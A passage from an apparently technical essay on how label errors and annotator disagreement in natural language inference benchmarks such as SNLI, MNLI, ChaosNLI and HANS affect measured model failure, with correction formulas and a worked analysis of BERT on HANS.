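Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, argue that "neutral" combines two situations. In a true neutral, the reader finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, while in a conflicting neutral there are strong reasons for both. For example, two people embracing may face opposite ways, or the same way if one is hugging the other from behind. When annotators fail to reach a majority on an item like this, SNLI gives it no gold label, and researchers usually leave it out.

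"Neutral" also covers a wide range of likelihoods. Nighojkar and colleagues discuss UNLI, a dataset in which people rated how likely SNLI hypotheses were, from 0 to 1. Two hypotheses each had four original votes for neutral and one for contradiction. The hypothesis that a singer performing on stage is on *American Idol* was rated 0.01, and the hypothesis that a boy in a kiddie pool is cooling off during the summer was rated 0.89. Both ratings seem quite sensible, since few singers ever appear on *American Idol* and a boy in a kiddie pool probably is cooling off in summer. Nighojkar and colleagues take such results as signs that raters didn't know where to put neutral items on the scale, which may be true in general.

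To support their distinction, Nighojkar and colleagues trained five language models on several ways of dividing the items into four classes. The models did worst when one class held all the low-agreement items, and better when they split just one label (neutral, entailment or contradiction) into high and low agreement. This is a fair argument against a catch-all "disagreement" label. Jiang and de Marneffe had similar trouble with a "complicated" class and preferred to let a model predict several labels.

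But the experiment doesn't show that low-agreement neutrals result from conflicting reasons, because the researchers used low agreement as a proxy for conflict. An item with three votes for neutral and two for entailment may have no argument for contradiction. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators' reasons would be a better basis than agreement, and explanations like VariErr's now make such a test possible.

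In a challenge set, it would be a mistake to label an item "neutral" because readers disagree about it. If half of careful readers answered "entailment" on a HANS item designed to break a heuristic, this rule would make the item neutral, which HANS counts as non-entailment. The original label would then be confirmed, and a model that answered "entailment" would be marked wrong even though half of the readers gave the same answer.

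Kalouli and colleagues propose recording a strict answer and a common-sense answer separately. Nighojkar and colleagues also criticize this proposal for not defining "strict" precisely. The complaint is reasonable, and anyone who records both answers should at least give annotators examples of the difference.

### Finding errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether programs could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 item-label pairs from most to least suspicious, and the table shows how many of the top 100 were errors:

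| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Metadata Archaeology (compares training patterns with those of known errors) | 18 |
| GPT-3.5, judging the explanations | 21 |
| Datamaps (flags labels that a small model finds unlikely during training) | 24 |
| Fewest votes among ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | 35 |
| Fewest votes among VariErr's four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4, judging the explanations | 46 |
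| Fewest acceptances by the other annotators | 47 |

GPT-4 found label errors about as well as the best human measure, but more than half of the labels it flagged weren't errors, and it missed nearly two thirds of the errors. Most of its false alarms were on items with several valid labels, so it had trouble telling errors from real disagreement. In the published example for the preprint item, a GPT model gave the rejected explanation for contradiction a 0.9 probability of making sense, as high as its score for either neutral explanation.

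The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the GPT models saw the explanations and the two training-based methods didn't. Vote counts also have an advantage, since labels with only one supporter most easily count as errors under VariErr's definition. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues used Datamaps to break ties in the four-annotator vote counts, average precision, a score for the whole ranking, rose from 40.8 to 50.4. These results are from 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may do better.

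Even a much better model shouldn't be used to judge the labels it is being tested on. Suppose a model fails 100 heuristic-breaking items, 20 of which have wrong labels. We then ask the same model whether each of its answers was defensible. It correctly answers yes for the 20, but it also answers yes for 60 of the other 80 because it relies on the same faulty heuristic again. We would then attribute 80% of the failures to wrong labels, when the true share is 20%.

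Using a different model only partly solves this. The models that Williams and colleagues tested on ANLI agreed more with each other than with the gold labels, so a second model may well make the same mistakes as the first. The second model may also have seen the test data. Weber-Genzel and colleagues note that the GPT models had already seen the MNLI sentence pairs, and a model that has memorized a benchmark's labels might judge wrong ones to be correct.

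It is safer to use models to choose which labels people should check. A reviewer who read GPT-4's top 100 labels would have found about three times as many errors as one who read 100 at random. Choi used two language models this way to check 300 classifications made by hand, and looked again at each sentence where a model disagreed or gave no answer. After some extra runs, this came to 71 sentences, and none of the original classifications changed.

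A list chosen this way can't provide an error rate, so people also need to check a random sample of the whole set.

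## Calculating how much failure the items can explain

Relabeling a sample gives an estimate of how many items have wrong labels, which can be used to calculate how much of the model's failure those items could explain. Let $F$ be the observed failure rate, the share of items on which the model's answer differs from the gold label, and let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong label. Both have to be measured on the same items. For a claim about a heuristic, these are the heuristic-breaking items, because the rate of wrong labels can be much higher among them than in the whole set.

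### Limits that hold for any model

With only a published score, there's no way to tell how many of the failures fall on mislabeled items. At one extreme, the model appears to fail every mislabeled item, so removing them takes $e$ away from both the failures and the total. At the other extreme, it appears to pass all of them, and removing them only shrinks the total. The failure rate on the correctly labeled items therefore lies between

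$$\frac{F-e}{1-e} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{F}{1-e}$$

where a negative lower limit becomes 0 and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1.

Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong. If the model fails 10% of the items, its failure rate on the correctly labeled ones is between 5.3% and 10.5%, so bad labels could explain up to half of its failures. If it fails 88% of the items, its failure rate on the correctly labeled ones is between 87.4% and 92.6%, and bad labels could explain at most 5.7% of its failures ($e/F$).

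These limits hold for any model, for three labels, and for any group of items set aside. If readers dispute 20% of the items, a model that fails 88% of the set still fails at least 85% of the rest. A model that fails 30% of the set could fail anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5% of the rest. That range is too wide to be of much use, so it's better to get the model's answer to each item and count its failures on the rest.

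### A correction when errors and answers are unrelated

An extra assumption turns the range into a single estimate. Suppose that there are two labels and that the model gives a truly wrong answer equally often on mislabeled and correctly labeled items. Call this true failure rate $t$. On correctly labeled items the model appears to fail when it is wrong, and on mislabeled items it appears to fail when it is right:

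$$F = (1-e)\,t + e\,(1-t), \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{F-e}{1-2e}$$

With 5% of the labels wrong, this gives:

| Observed failure | Limits for correctly labeled items | Corrected failure | Most that bad labels could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% to 10.5% | 5.6% | 50% of failures |
| 30% | 26.3% to 31.6% | 27.8% | 17% |
| 50% | 47.4% to 52.6% | 50% | 10% |
| 88% | 87.4% to 92.6% | 92.2% | 5.7% |

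The correction lowers the failure rate in the top rows but raises it in the last one, because a wrong answer to a mislabeled item matches the wrong label and is scored as correct. If a test has 1,000 items, 50 of them mislabeled, a model with a true failure rate of 92.2% fails about 876 of the 950 correctly labeled items. It also answers about 46 of the 50 mislabeled items wrongly, but those answers are scored as correct. Only the other 4 count as failures, for a total of 880. Random label errors move every score towards chance, so they lower the score of a good model and raise the score of one that is below chance.

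With three labels the correction is slightly larger, because a wrong answer on a mislabeled item may not match the wrong label and so still counts as an error. If wrong answers divide evenly between the two remaining labels, the denominator becomes $1-1.5e$, and an observed error rate of 10% falls to 5.4% instead of 5.6%.

Uncertainty about $e$ matters much more for good models. If a sample only shows that between 3% and 8% of labels are wrong, an observed failure rate of 10% corrects to between 2.4% and 7.4%, while an observed rate of 88% corrects to between 90% and 95%.

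The assumption behind the correction fails badly when every item has the same gold label and the model favors one answer. If every gold label is "non-entailment" and a model answers "entailment" to 88% of the items regardless of their content, it fails 88% of the correctly labeled items. That is already the observed rate, so correcting it to 92% would be a mistake. The model is right far more often on the mislabeled items, because "entailment" is the right answer there. For heuristic-breaking items, the limits are therefore safer than the correction.

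The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a model has learned the wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for label errors by examining which models answer which items correctly. One of the reward models it covers (models that score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the paper detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. This could mean that the model had seen the benchmark or had been tuned too closely to it. Such a model is marked correct on mislabeled items that it got wrong, and the correction would miss these failures. A corrected rate below 0 or above 1 is a clear sign that either the assumption or the estimate of $e$ is wrong.

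### Comparing the same items before and after an alteration

Stress tests that inherit their labels, such as Naik and colleagues' negation test, also inherit the wrong ones. Comparing each item with its unaltered version removes most of the effect of those labels. If true failure rises from $t_0$ to $t_1$ and the same labels are wrong both times, the observed rise is

$$F_1 - F_0 = (1-2e)(t_1 - t_0)$$

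The part of the failure rate that comes from $e$ alone appears in both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose true failure rises from 10% to 30% and 5% of the labels are wrong. The observed rates are then 14% and 32%. The observed rise is 18 points, close to the true 20, whereas the full 32% could be mistaken for the effect of the alteration if it were the only score reported. The remaining error makes the effect look smaller, so it can't create an effect where there is none.

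The formula again assumes that label errors are unrelated to the model's answers. Even without that assumption, an inherited wrong label can affect the comparison only if the model changes its answer to that item. If the alteration should leave the label unchanged, researchers can also ignore the gold labels and count how often the model changes its answer.

Labels that the alteration makes wrong don't cancel out. If adding a phrase changes the right answer to another 3% of the items, a model whose true failure rate stays at 10% will appear to get 2.4 points worse. That is enough to produce a small false effect, but not a large one. Researchers should therefore have both the altered and unaltered versions of each item labeled, preferably by different people, so that nobody simply repeats an earlier answer.

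### Scoring by whole groups

A contrast set is a small group of nearly identical items whose answers may differ. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed giving a model credit for a group only if it answers every item correctly. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives the example of two questions, one asking whether the plant genus Marsilea or Brabejum has more species and the other asking which has fewer. A model that answers "Marsilea" to both gets one question right but gets no credit for the pair. This makes group scoring a good way to expose shortcuts.

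It also makes label errors more costly, because a single wrong label is enough to make a perfect model fail the whole group. If errors fall independently, the share of groups of $k$ items with at least one wrong label is $1-(1-e)^k$:

| Wrong labels | Groups of 2 | Groups of 3 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% | 65% |

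With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect model would score only 77% on groups of five. If a model is right 95% of the time on each item independently, the wrong labels lower its score from 95% to 90.5% on single items and from 77% to 61% on groups of five.

In practice, errors often cluster. If whoever wrote the plant questions had the species counts backwards, both labels would be wrong, but only one pair would be spoiled. The share of spoiled groups can range from $e$, if errors always fill whole groups, to $ke$, if no two errors share a group. For groups of five with 5% of labels wrong, that range is 5% to 25%, so it's better to count the spoiled groups in a sample than to rely on the formula.

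### Failure where people agree

When many people have labeled each item, a more direct check is whether the model still fails on items that nearly everyone labels the same way. Neither wrong labels nor ambiguity can explain failures on those items.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal sorted their SNLI and MNLI items by how much the 100 annotators disagreed and divided them into groups of about equal size. They tested models trained on SNLI and MNLI, including BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy was about 90% in the group with the most agreement and about 50% in the group with the least, where most models scored below 60%. For comparison, always giving the most common label would score 46% on the MNLI items and 54% on the SNLI items.

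So the models were close to guessing on the most divided items, but this is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. If 55% of careful readers choose one label, a reader picked at random will match the majority only 55% of the time. A model that understood both sentences perfectly could do no better unless it could also predict which reading is slightly more popular.

Madaan and colleagues found the same pattern for Llama 3.1 405B, whose accuracy fell steadily as annotators disagreed more. The trend was weaker for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because small models also fail many clear items, while large models fail mostly on items where people disagree.

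*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides more recent evidence from outside NLI, using studies in which people sorted texts into categories following a codebook. It compares each of 13 language models with one human coder at a time, who has no part in deciding which texts count as divisive. The models agreed with that coder much less often on texts that divided people, and also disagreed more with each other. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the codebook rather than errors specific to one model.

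That conclusion is plausible, but these results don't fully establish it. Texts that divide people may have a right answer that is hard to find, so both people and models often miss it. As with the townsfolk of Salisbury, annotators can split because many of them make the same mistake. A model's failures on items with near-unanimous labels are therefore strong evidence against it, but disagreement among annotators doesn't show that the model's answer was acceptable.

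### What happens when new labels replace the old ones

Another approach is to rescore the same answers with new labels, as Madaan and colleagues did with ChaosNLI's majority labels. The table gives accuracy before and after the change. The last two rows show older models that Nie, Zhou and Bansal had scored the same way.

| Model | MNLI, original labels | MNLI, new labels | SNLI, original labels | SNLI, new labels |
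|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| BERT-large | 61.2% | 56.9% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 67.4% | 63.5% | 74.9% | 78.7% |

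(The averages that Madaan and colleagues print below their results don't match the individual rows, so the per-model figures are the ones to use.)

The new labels don't help every model. Under them, all nine of the older models lost accuracy on MNLI and gained on SNLI. The models had trained on MNLI's original labels and may have learned the conventions behind them, but they had also trained on SNLI's original labels and still gained there. Part of the SNLI gain could come from a change in how common each label is. The most common label covers 45% of the items under the original SNLI labels and 54% under the new ones, which helps any model that favors that label.

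Llama 3.1 405B gained only 5.6 points overall from the new labels, although they differ from the old ones on 32% of MNLI items. Since only those items can affect the gain, the model matched the new label on them about 18 percentage points more often than the old one. If its answer always matched one of the two, it matched the new label on 59% of the changed items and the old label on 41%. In that case, nearly 19% of all items went from failure to success and 13% went from success to failure.

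ChaosNLI covers about a sixth of MNLI's development set, so the gain across the full set would be roughly 0.9 points if no other labels changed.

The new majority label isn't always better, either. In one item that Madaan and colleagues discuss, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's. The hypothesis is that the speaker thought they would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The original label is neutral, but 66 of the 100 annotators chose entailment, as did the model. "Best" follows from "better" only if there were just two campaigns, so neutral looks at least as good. Rescoring counts the model's answer as correct, although the model may have overlooked the possibility of a third campaign.

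### Corrections by experts

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had experts decide which labels were wrong. They took 160 items from each of four datasets for judging whether one text is factually consistent with another, a task close to entailment. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 together produced one label for each item. Where it differed from the original, two of the researchers labeled the item without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

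| Dataset | Joint answer differed from the label | Label was wrong | Differences explained by wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue replies) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (claims about Wikipedia text) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

PAWS is the closest of these to HANS. Many of its sentence pairs come from swapping words, so two sentences can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning. Wrong labels also explain the least in PAWS, where 26 of the 36 apparent failures in the sample remained after the experts' review. With so few items, the true share that wrong labels explain could easily be 15% or 45%, but they probably don't explain most of the failures.

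After the corrections, GPT-4's accuracy across the four datasets rose from 73% to 83%, while that of DeBERTa-v3, a fine-tuned model, fell from 76% to 73%. DeBERTa-v3 also dropped from second to eighth among nine models ranked by ROC AUC. It had trained on other items from the same datasets, with their errors uncorrected. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it had learned to answer "consistent" too rarely. On the mislabeled items, "consistent" was the right answer 58% of the time, but DeBERTa-v3 gave it only 36% of the time. Wrong labels can therefore make a model look worse or better, depending partly on whether it learned from similar labels.

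Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They corrected a test in which a model chooses the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, three lexicographers reviewed them independently, and a majority decided each outcome. This changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. Philippov and colleagues then scored the same stored predictions under the old and new labels, so changes in the models could not affect the comparison. Large language models gained 1.7 to 3.8 points, while older systems trained on hand-labeled text gained 0.3 to 0.7.

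The older systems may have gained less because they had learned from text with similar errors. But the way the panel chose labels for review could also explain the difference. If the panel tended to flag items on which language models disagreed with the gold label, the corrections would favor language models.

Some changed labels are not corrected errors. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, relabeled tweets for stance, sentiment and hate speech and report error rates of 32%, 23% and 49%, respectively. They also collected other posts by each tweet's author, and for stance and sentiment the new label describes that person's overall attitude. The original label "neutral" may therefore be correct for a vague tweet even if its author has a clear attitude. The hate-speech sample contained only tweets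 on which the original annotators had disagreed. The language models did well on the new labels, but they also received the extra posts, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better labels.

### Why checking only the failures isn't enough

Checking only the items that a model got wrong is an efficient way to find label errors, but it gives a biased estimate of how much they matter, because a wrong label can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct. In one PAWS pair, the first sentence says that David was born "with his twin Charles", and the second says "with his twin father Charles". The experts corrected the original label, "consistent", but they reviewed the item only because GPT-4 and PaLM2 had disagreed with that label. A model that relied on shared words would have answered "consistent" and received credit, so an audit of its failures would have missed this item.

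Nahum and colleagues' design creates the bias because experts reviewed an item only when the joint answer differed from its label. Every correction therefore turned an apparent failure into a success, and the joint answer's score could only rise. Its average failure rate across the datasets fell from 28% to 15%. If label errors are unrelated to the joint answers, the correction formula fits these numbers when 16% of all labels are wrong and true failure is about 18%. About 3% of the items would then have a wrong label that the joint answer shares, and experts would not have reviewed them. The improvement would still be large, but somewhat smaller than reported.

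Removing items instead of relabeling them causes a similar bias. For *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 279 pairs based on sentences from mathematics papers. When at least four of five language models disagreed with the human label, the mathematicians on the team discussed the pair again and removed it if they found it controversial. Some of these pairs look doubtful. For instance, people disagreed about whether axioms that "resemble" others can be the same axioms. But the team never rechecked pairs that the models got "right", however controversial they were. Dropping a failed item always raises a model's accuracy, so a rule that only drops failed items can't give a neutral result.

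Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, shows how much the result can depend on checking a model's successes as well as its errors. The study uses ImageNet-Hard, an image recognition benchmark made up of images that an earlier model had repeatedly failed to classify. Guo rescored models using classes that people had identified in the images from scratch. For the best model, 26% of the apparent errors became correct answers, but 13% of the apparent successes became errors. Its accuracy changed by only 1.0 point, and the margin of error includes zero. These figures imply that the model originally scored about 64%, so checking only its errors would have raised its accuracy by roughly 9 points.

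### Comparing failures with successes

Another problem with audits for ambiguity is that a reader who looks hard enough can find some room for interpretation in many sentences. That may be partly why Madaan and colleagues found ambiguity in all 40 of Llama's errors. In one of them, 31 of 100 annotators agreed with the model. The premise is that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, but the model chose neutral, and the Cubans' objections don't establish what the speaker thinks of the idea.

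That is a fair defense of the model's answer. But Madaan and colleagues also give an example where an equally debatable answer counted as correct. The premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. The model answered contradiction, which matched the gold label, but only 40 annotators chose contradiction, while 48 chose entailment. Madaan and colleagues don't report how many of the model's correct answers are this debatable. There could be many, since all the examples they print come from ChaosNLI's disputed items.

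How much ambiguity explains depends heavily on the missing figure, the share of the model's successes that the same readers would call ambiguous. Even if all 40 of the failures they checked are ambiguous, up to about 9% of all the model's failures could still be on clear items. Suppose the model fails 10% of a test. If the readers would call 20% of its successes ambiguous, it fails at most 1.2% of the clear items, and ambiguity explains nearly all the failures. If they would call 90% of its successes ambiguous, it could fail up to 8.9% of the clear items, and ambiguity might explain almost none of the failures.

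Other audits do include a comparison. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 81% of the flagged items were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, compared with 11% of all images. In both cases, the lower figure shows that the reviewers weren't finding fault with everything.

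A sound audit takes random samples of both failures and successes, mixes them, and hides both the gold labels and the model's answers from the reviewers. If $a$ is the share of failures with a wrong label and $b$ is the share of successes with one, then with two labels the true failure rate is

$$t = F(1-a) + (1-F)\,b$$

This formula holds whether or not label errors are related to the model's answers. Suppose a model fails 10% of a test and reviewers find wrong labels on 40 of 100 failures. If none of the successes are mislabeled, the true failure rate is 6%. If 2% of the successes are mislabeled, the rate is 7.8%, and if 4.4% are, it is 10%.

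A model with few failures therefore needs a large sample of successes for a reliable answer. Even if none of 100 sampled successes has a wrong label, about 3% of all successes could still have one, which would add 2.7 points to the failure rate. Finding none among 300 reduces this to about 0.9 points. A model that fails 88% of the items needs much less checking, because its successes make up only 12% of the test. Even if 5% of those had wrong labels, the failure rate would rise by only 0.6 points.

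## A worked case: do faulty labels explain the HANS result?

HANS is a good case for these calculations because McCoy and colleagues published BERT's score on every template and had people label some of the items.

### How people did on HANS

McCoy and colleagues took 20 items from each of HANS's 114 categories and had five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label each item. Every worker labeled 57 HANS items and 10 control items for $2. Five of the controls repeated the premise as the hypothesis, and the other five negated it, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The doctor did not see the lawyer". The researchers excluded anyone who got any control wrong, which removed 105 workers and left 95. The excluded workers had spent an average of 4.2 seconds per item, compared with 8.9 seconds for the rest, so many of them were probably rushing.

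After this screening, the data no longer had "five workers per item." The full design needs 11,400 judgments (114 × 20 × 5), exactly the number that 200 workers produce at 57 items each, so the five judgments per item must include those of the discarded workers. The remaining 95 workers gave 5,415 judgments, or about 2.4 per item. That is plenty for estimating overall accuracy, but far too few to show which label most people would give a particular item.

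The 95 workers matched the gold label 76% of the time, with 75% accuracy on entailment items and 77% on items that break the heuristics. McCoy and colleagues compare this with an earlier study in which workers from the same platform reached 92% accuracy on MNLI, so people also find HANS harder than MNLI.

The three linguists, who hadn't heard of the project, did much better and matched the gold label on 97% of their 114 items. About 10 of their 342 answers disagreed with the label, so a majority of the linguists could have rejected it on at most about five items. This is good support for the labels as a whole, although experts tend to be strict about entailment, and a disputed word such as "probably" received only three expert judgments.

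### How much of BERT's failure the labels can cover

The table shows BERT's accuracy on each of the 15 heuristic-breaking templates.

| Heuristic | Template | Example | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% |
| | Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% |
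| | Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 18% |
| | Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 25% |
| | "And" | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 39% |
| Subsequence | Shortened relative clause | The senators paid in the office danced → The senators paid in the office | 0% |
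| | Relative clause on subject | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor → The senator saw the actor | 1% |
| | Missing "that" | The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary | 2% |
| | Prepositional phrase on subject | The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 6% |
| | Missing comma | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived → The actors presented the doctors | 10% |
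| Constituent | Main clause next to "if" or "unless" | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned → The doctors resigned | 0% |
| | "Or" | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 1% |
| | Adverb | Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | 8% |
| | Clause under "said" and similar verbs | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 22% |
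| | Clause under "if" or "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 50% |

BERT's average accuracy on these items is 12%, so it fails 88% of them. Wrong labels could explain at most 7% of those failures. This bound assumes that every dissenting answer from the linguists exposed a wrong label, that all of these labels were on heuristic-breaking items, and that about half of the 114 categories are heuristic-breaking. Roughly 6% of the labels in those categories would then be wrong.

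A far more generous assumption is that crowd workers were right whenever they answered "entailment" to heuristic-breaking items, which they did 23% of the time, so 23% of the labels are wrong. BERT would still fail at least 84% of the correctly labeled items. For that figure to fall to 50%, the rate for random guessing, 76% of the labels would have to be wrong, and BERT's answer to every mislabeled item would have to have been marked as an error.

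The results by template support the same conclusion without relying on bounds. A reader might dispute labels in four of the templates: the one with the missing comma, the one with "said", the one with "probably" and the one that puts the main clause next to "unless". If we drop all four, BERT still fails 87% of the remaining items. It also fails almost all of the swapped-subject and passive items, whose labels are beyond dispute.

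So faulty labels don't explain the HANS result. But BERT doesn't simply apply the lexical overlap heuristic, because a model that did would score 0% in every row of the table.

### Separating accuracy from bias

A model can score badly on heuristic-breaking items because it can't tell them from entailment items, or because it answers "entailment" too readily. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these two causes separately, starting from two rates. The hit rate $H$ is how often the model answers "entailment" when the gold label is entailment, and the false alarm rate $F_A$ is how often it answers "entailment" when the gold label is not entailment.

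The theory assumes that each item gives the reader some impression of how strongly the premise supports the hypothesis, and that the reader answers "entailment" when the impression is above a cutoff. The impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of item. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centers of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written $c$, is how far the cutoff lies from the midpoint between them:

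$$d' = z(H) - z(F_A), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F_A)\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. A sensitivity of 0 means the reader can't tell the two kinds of item apart, and a negative bias means the reader leans towards "entailment".

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
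| Crowd workers | 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −1.61 |

The crowd workers had almost no bias, while BERT had a very strong one. BERT was also less sensitive, though it could still partly distinguish the two kinds of item. With its sensitivity unchanged and no bias, it would have scored about 67% on HANS as a whole instead of 55%. By this analysis, bias accounts for about 12 of the 21 points between BERT and the crowd workers, and lower sensitivity accounts for the other 9.

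BERT's sensitivity is the least certain estimate here, because it changes a lot with small changes in a hit rate near 1. McCoy and colleagues' summary figures imply a hit rate of 0.97, slightly below the average of their template results, which lowers the sensitivity to about 0.75. The bias barely changes, and it would still be −1.53 if 23% of the heuristic-breaking labels were wrong and BERT had failed all of those items.

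Comparing hits and false alarms also helps to explain BERT's better scores on individual templates. BERT scored 39% on the "and" template, which means it wrongly answered "entailment" to 61% of the items. On the matching entailment template ("The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" → "The secretaries saw the actors"), it correctly answered "entailment" to 77%, an unusually low score. These two rates give a sensitivity of only about 0.5, so much of the 39% comes from BERT answering "entailment" less often to these sentences in general, whether or not that answer is right.

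The 50% score on clauses under "if" and "unless" is more impressive. For premises like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", BERT correctly labelled "The banker ran" as entailed essentially every time, so it must have learned some difference between "because" and "unless". BERT probably has a strong bias towards "entailment" when the words overlap, which certain words can partly override.

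### Whether people use the heuristics too

McCoy and colleagues argue that the heuristics probably did not cause the human errors, because people made about as many errors on entailment items as on items where the heuristics give the wrong answer. Someone who relied on shared words should do far better on the entailment items, as BERT did.

This argument has some merit. The heuristics give the right answer to every entailment item, so they can't explain why people got 25% of those items wrong. If whatever caused those errors was equally common in the non-entailment half of HANS, it would explain all of people's errors there too.

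Inattention would affect both halves equally. A worker who flips a coin on 48% of the items and gets the rest right would score 76% on each half. But that worker would pass all ten controls only about 6% of the time (0.76^10), whereas 95 of the 200 workers passed. Constant inattention can't explain most of the errors. Workers may instead have guessed only on difficult sentences, which such easy controls can't detect.

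Balanced errors can also come from two opposite tendencies. Suppose some workers answer "non-entailment" whenever they are unsure, while others answer "entailment" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. The first group could produce the 25% error rate on entailment items, and the second could produce the 23% rate on heuristic-breaking items. Errors would then be balanced even though the heuristic caused every error on the heuristic-breaking items. The controls wouldn't remove the workers who rely on shared words, because these workers would correctly accept a repeated sentence and reject a negated one, which contains new words.

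The balance between the two halves therefore doesn't rule out that people use the heuristics. But given the workers' error rate, the heuristics could have misled them on at most 23% of heuristic-breaking items, compared with up to 88% for BERT.

Even with an average error rate of 23%, most people could follow a heuristic on some templates. Error rates of 75% on three of the 15 templates and 10% on the other twelve would also average 23%. The most likely candidates are the garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong first interpretation. Several of the subsequence templates come from research on how people misread such sentences. The experiment by Christianson and others, in which some readers concluded that Jerry had played the violin, used the same construction as the missing-comma template.

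McCoy and colleagues cite that experiment to explain why people find HANS difficult, but it complicates their claim about the heuristics. A reader who concludes that "the actors presented the doctors" gives the same answer as the subsequence heuristic. But the reader may have misparsed the sentence and then drawn a valid inference from that misparse, without using any rule about shared words.

The same could be true of BERT on those templates. That explanation is much less plausible for the swapped subjects, because no one misparses "The senators mentioned the artist."

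Human accuracy by template would do much to settle this, but McCoy and colleagues report only pooled figures. They should have enough data to break the results down, since their 5,415 judgments average about 180 per template. If most people answered "entailment" on the missing-comma template, the gold label would still be right, but BERT's failure there would look much more like a human error.

### The same items with different training runs

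Another way to test the labels' role is to keep the HANS items fixed and vary the model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but on the heuristic-breaking items for lexical overlap they ranged from 5% to 55%, and on the swapped subjects alone from 0% to 66%. Every model got the same items and labels, so the spread must come from differences in the models' answers, which label faults can't cause. A wrong label can still make the better of two models look worse.

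This is further evidence that BERT's failures are real, but it weakens any general claim about BERT. The 16% that McCoy and colleagues first reported for lexical overlap came from a single model, and another run could have given 55%. Scores for the subsequence and constituent heuristics were much more stable. *UNMASK* reports the same pattern over just three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points for lexical overlap but only about 1 point for each of the other two heuristics. Whether a model relies on lexical overlap therefore depends on the training run, so a single run isn't enough to establish it for BERT in general.

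When many models all fail the same item, its label may be wrong. The 100 models all failed the same 526 of the 9,815 items in MNLI's development set, and the researchers think some of those items' labels are arguably wrong. One of the 526 is the disputed item about working on Liddy's campaign.

Differences in training can change HANS scores even when the model and the data stay the same. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained the same version of BERT with two training programs. The model averaged 54% on HANS with one and 69% with the other, while its accuracy on MNLI was about 84% both times. Longer training helped, and so did larger models, though only above a certain size. RoBERTa-large, the best model they tested, reached 80% to 82%.

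RoBERTa's result is evidence that most of the labels are right. Its average of 82% over the two halves means it matched at least 64% of the labels in each half. It was trained on MNLI, not HANS, so it couldn't have learned the labels from the templates. If most of the heuristic-breaking labels were wrong, a better model would be unlikely to match so many of them while also doing well on the entailment items.

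### What retraining on similar items shows

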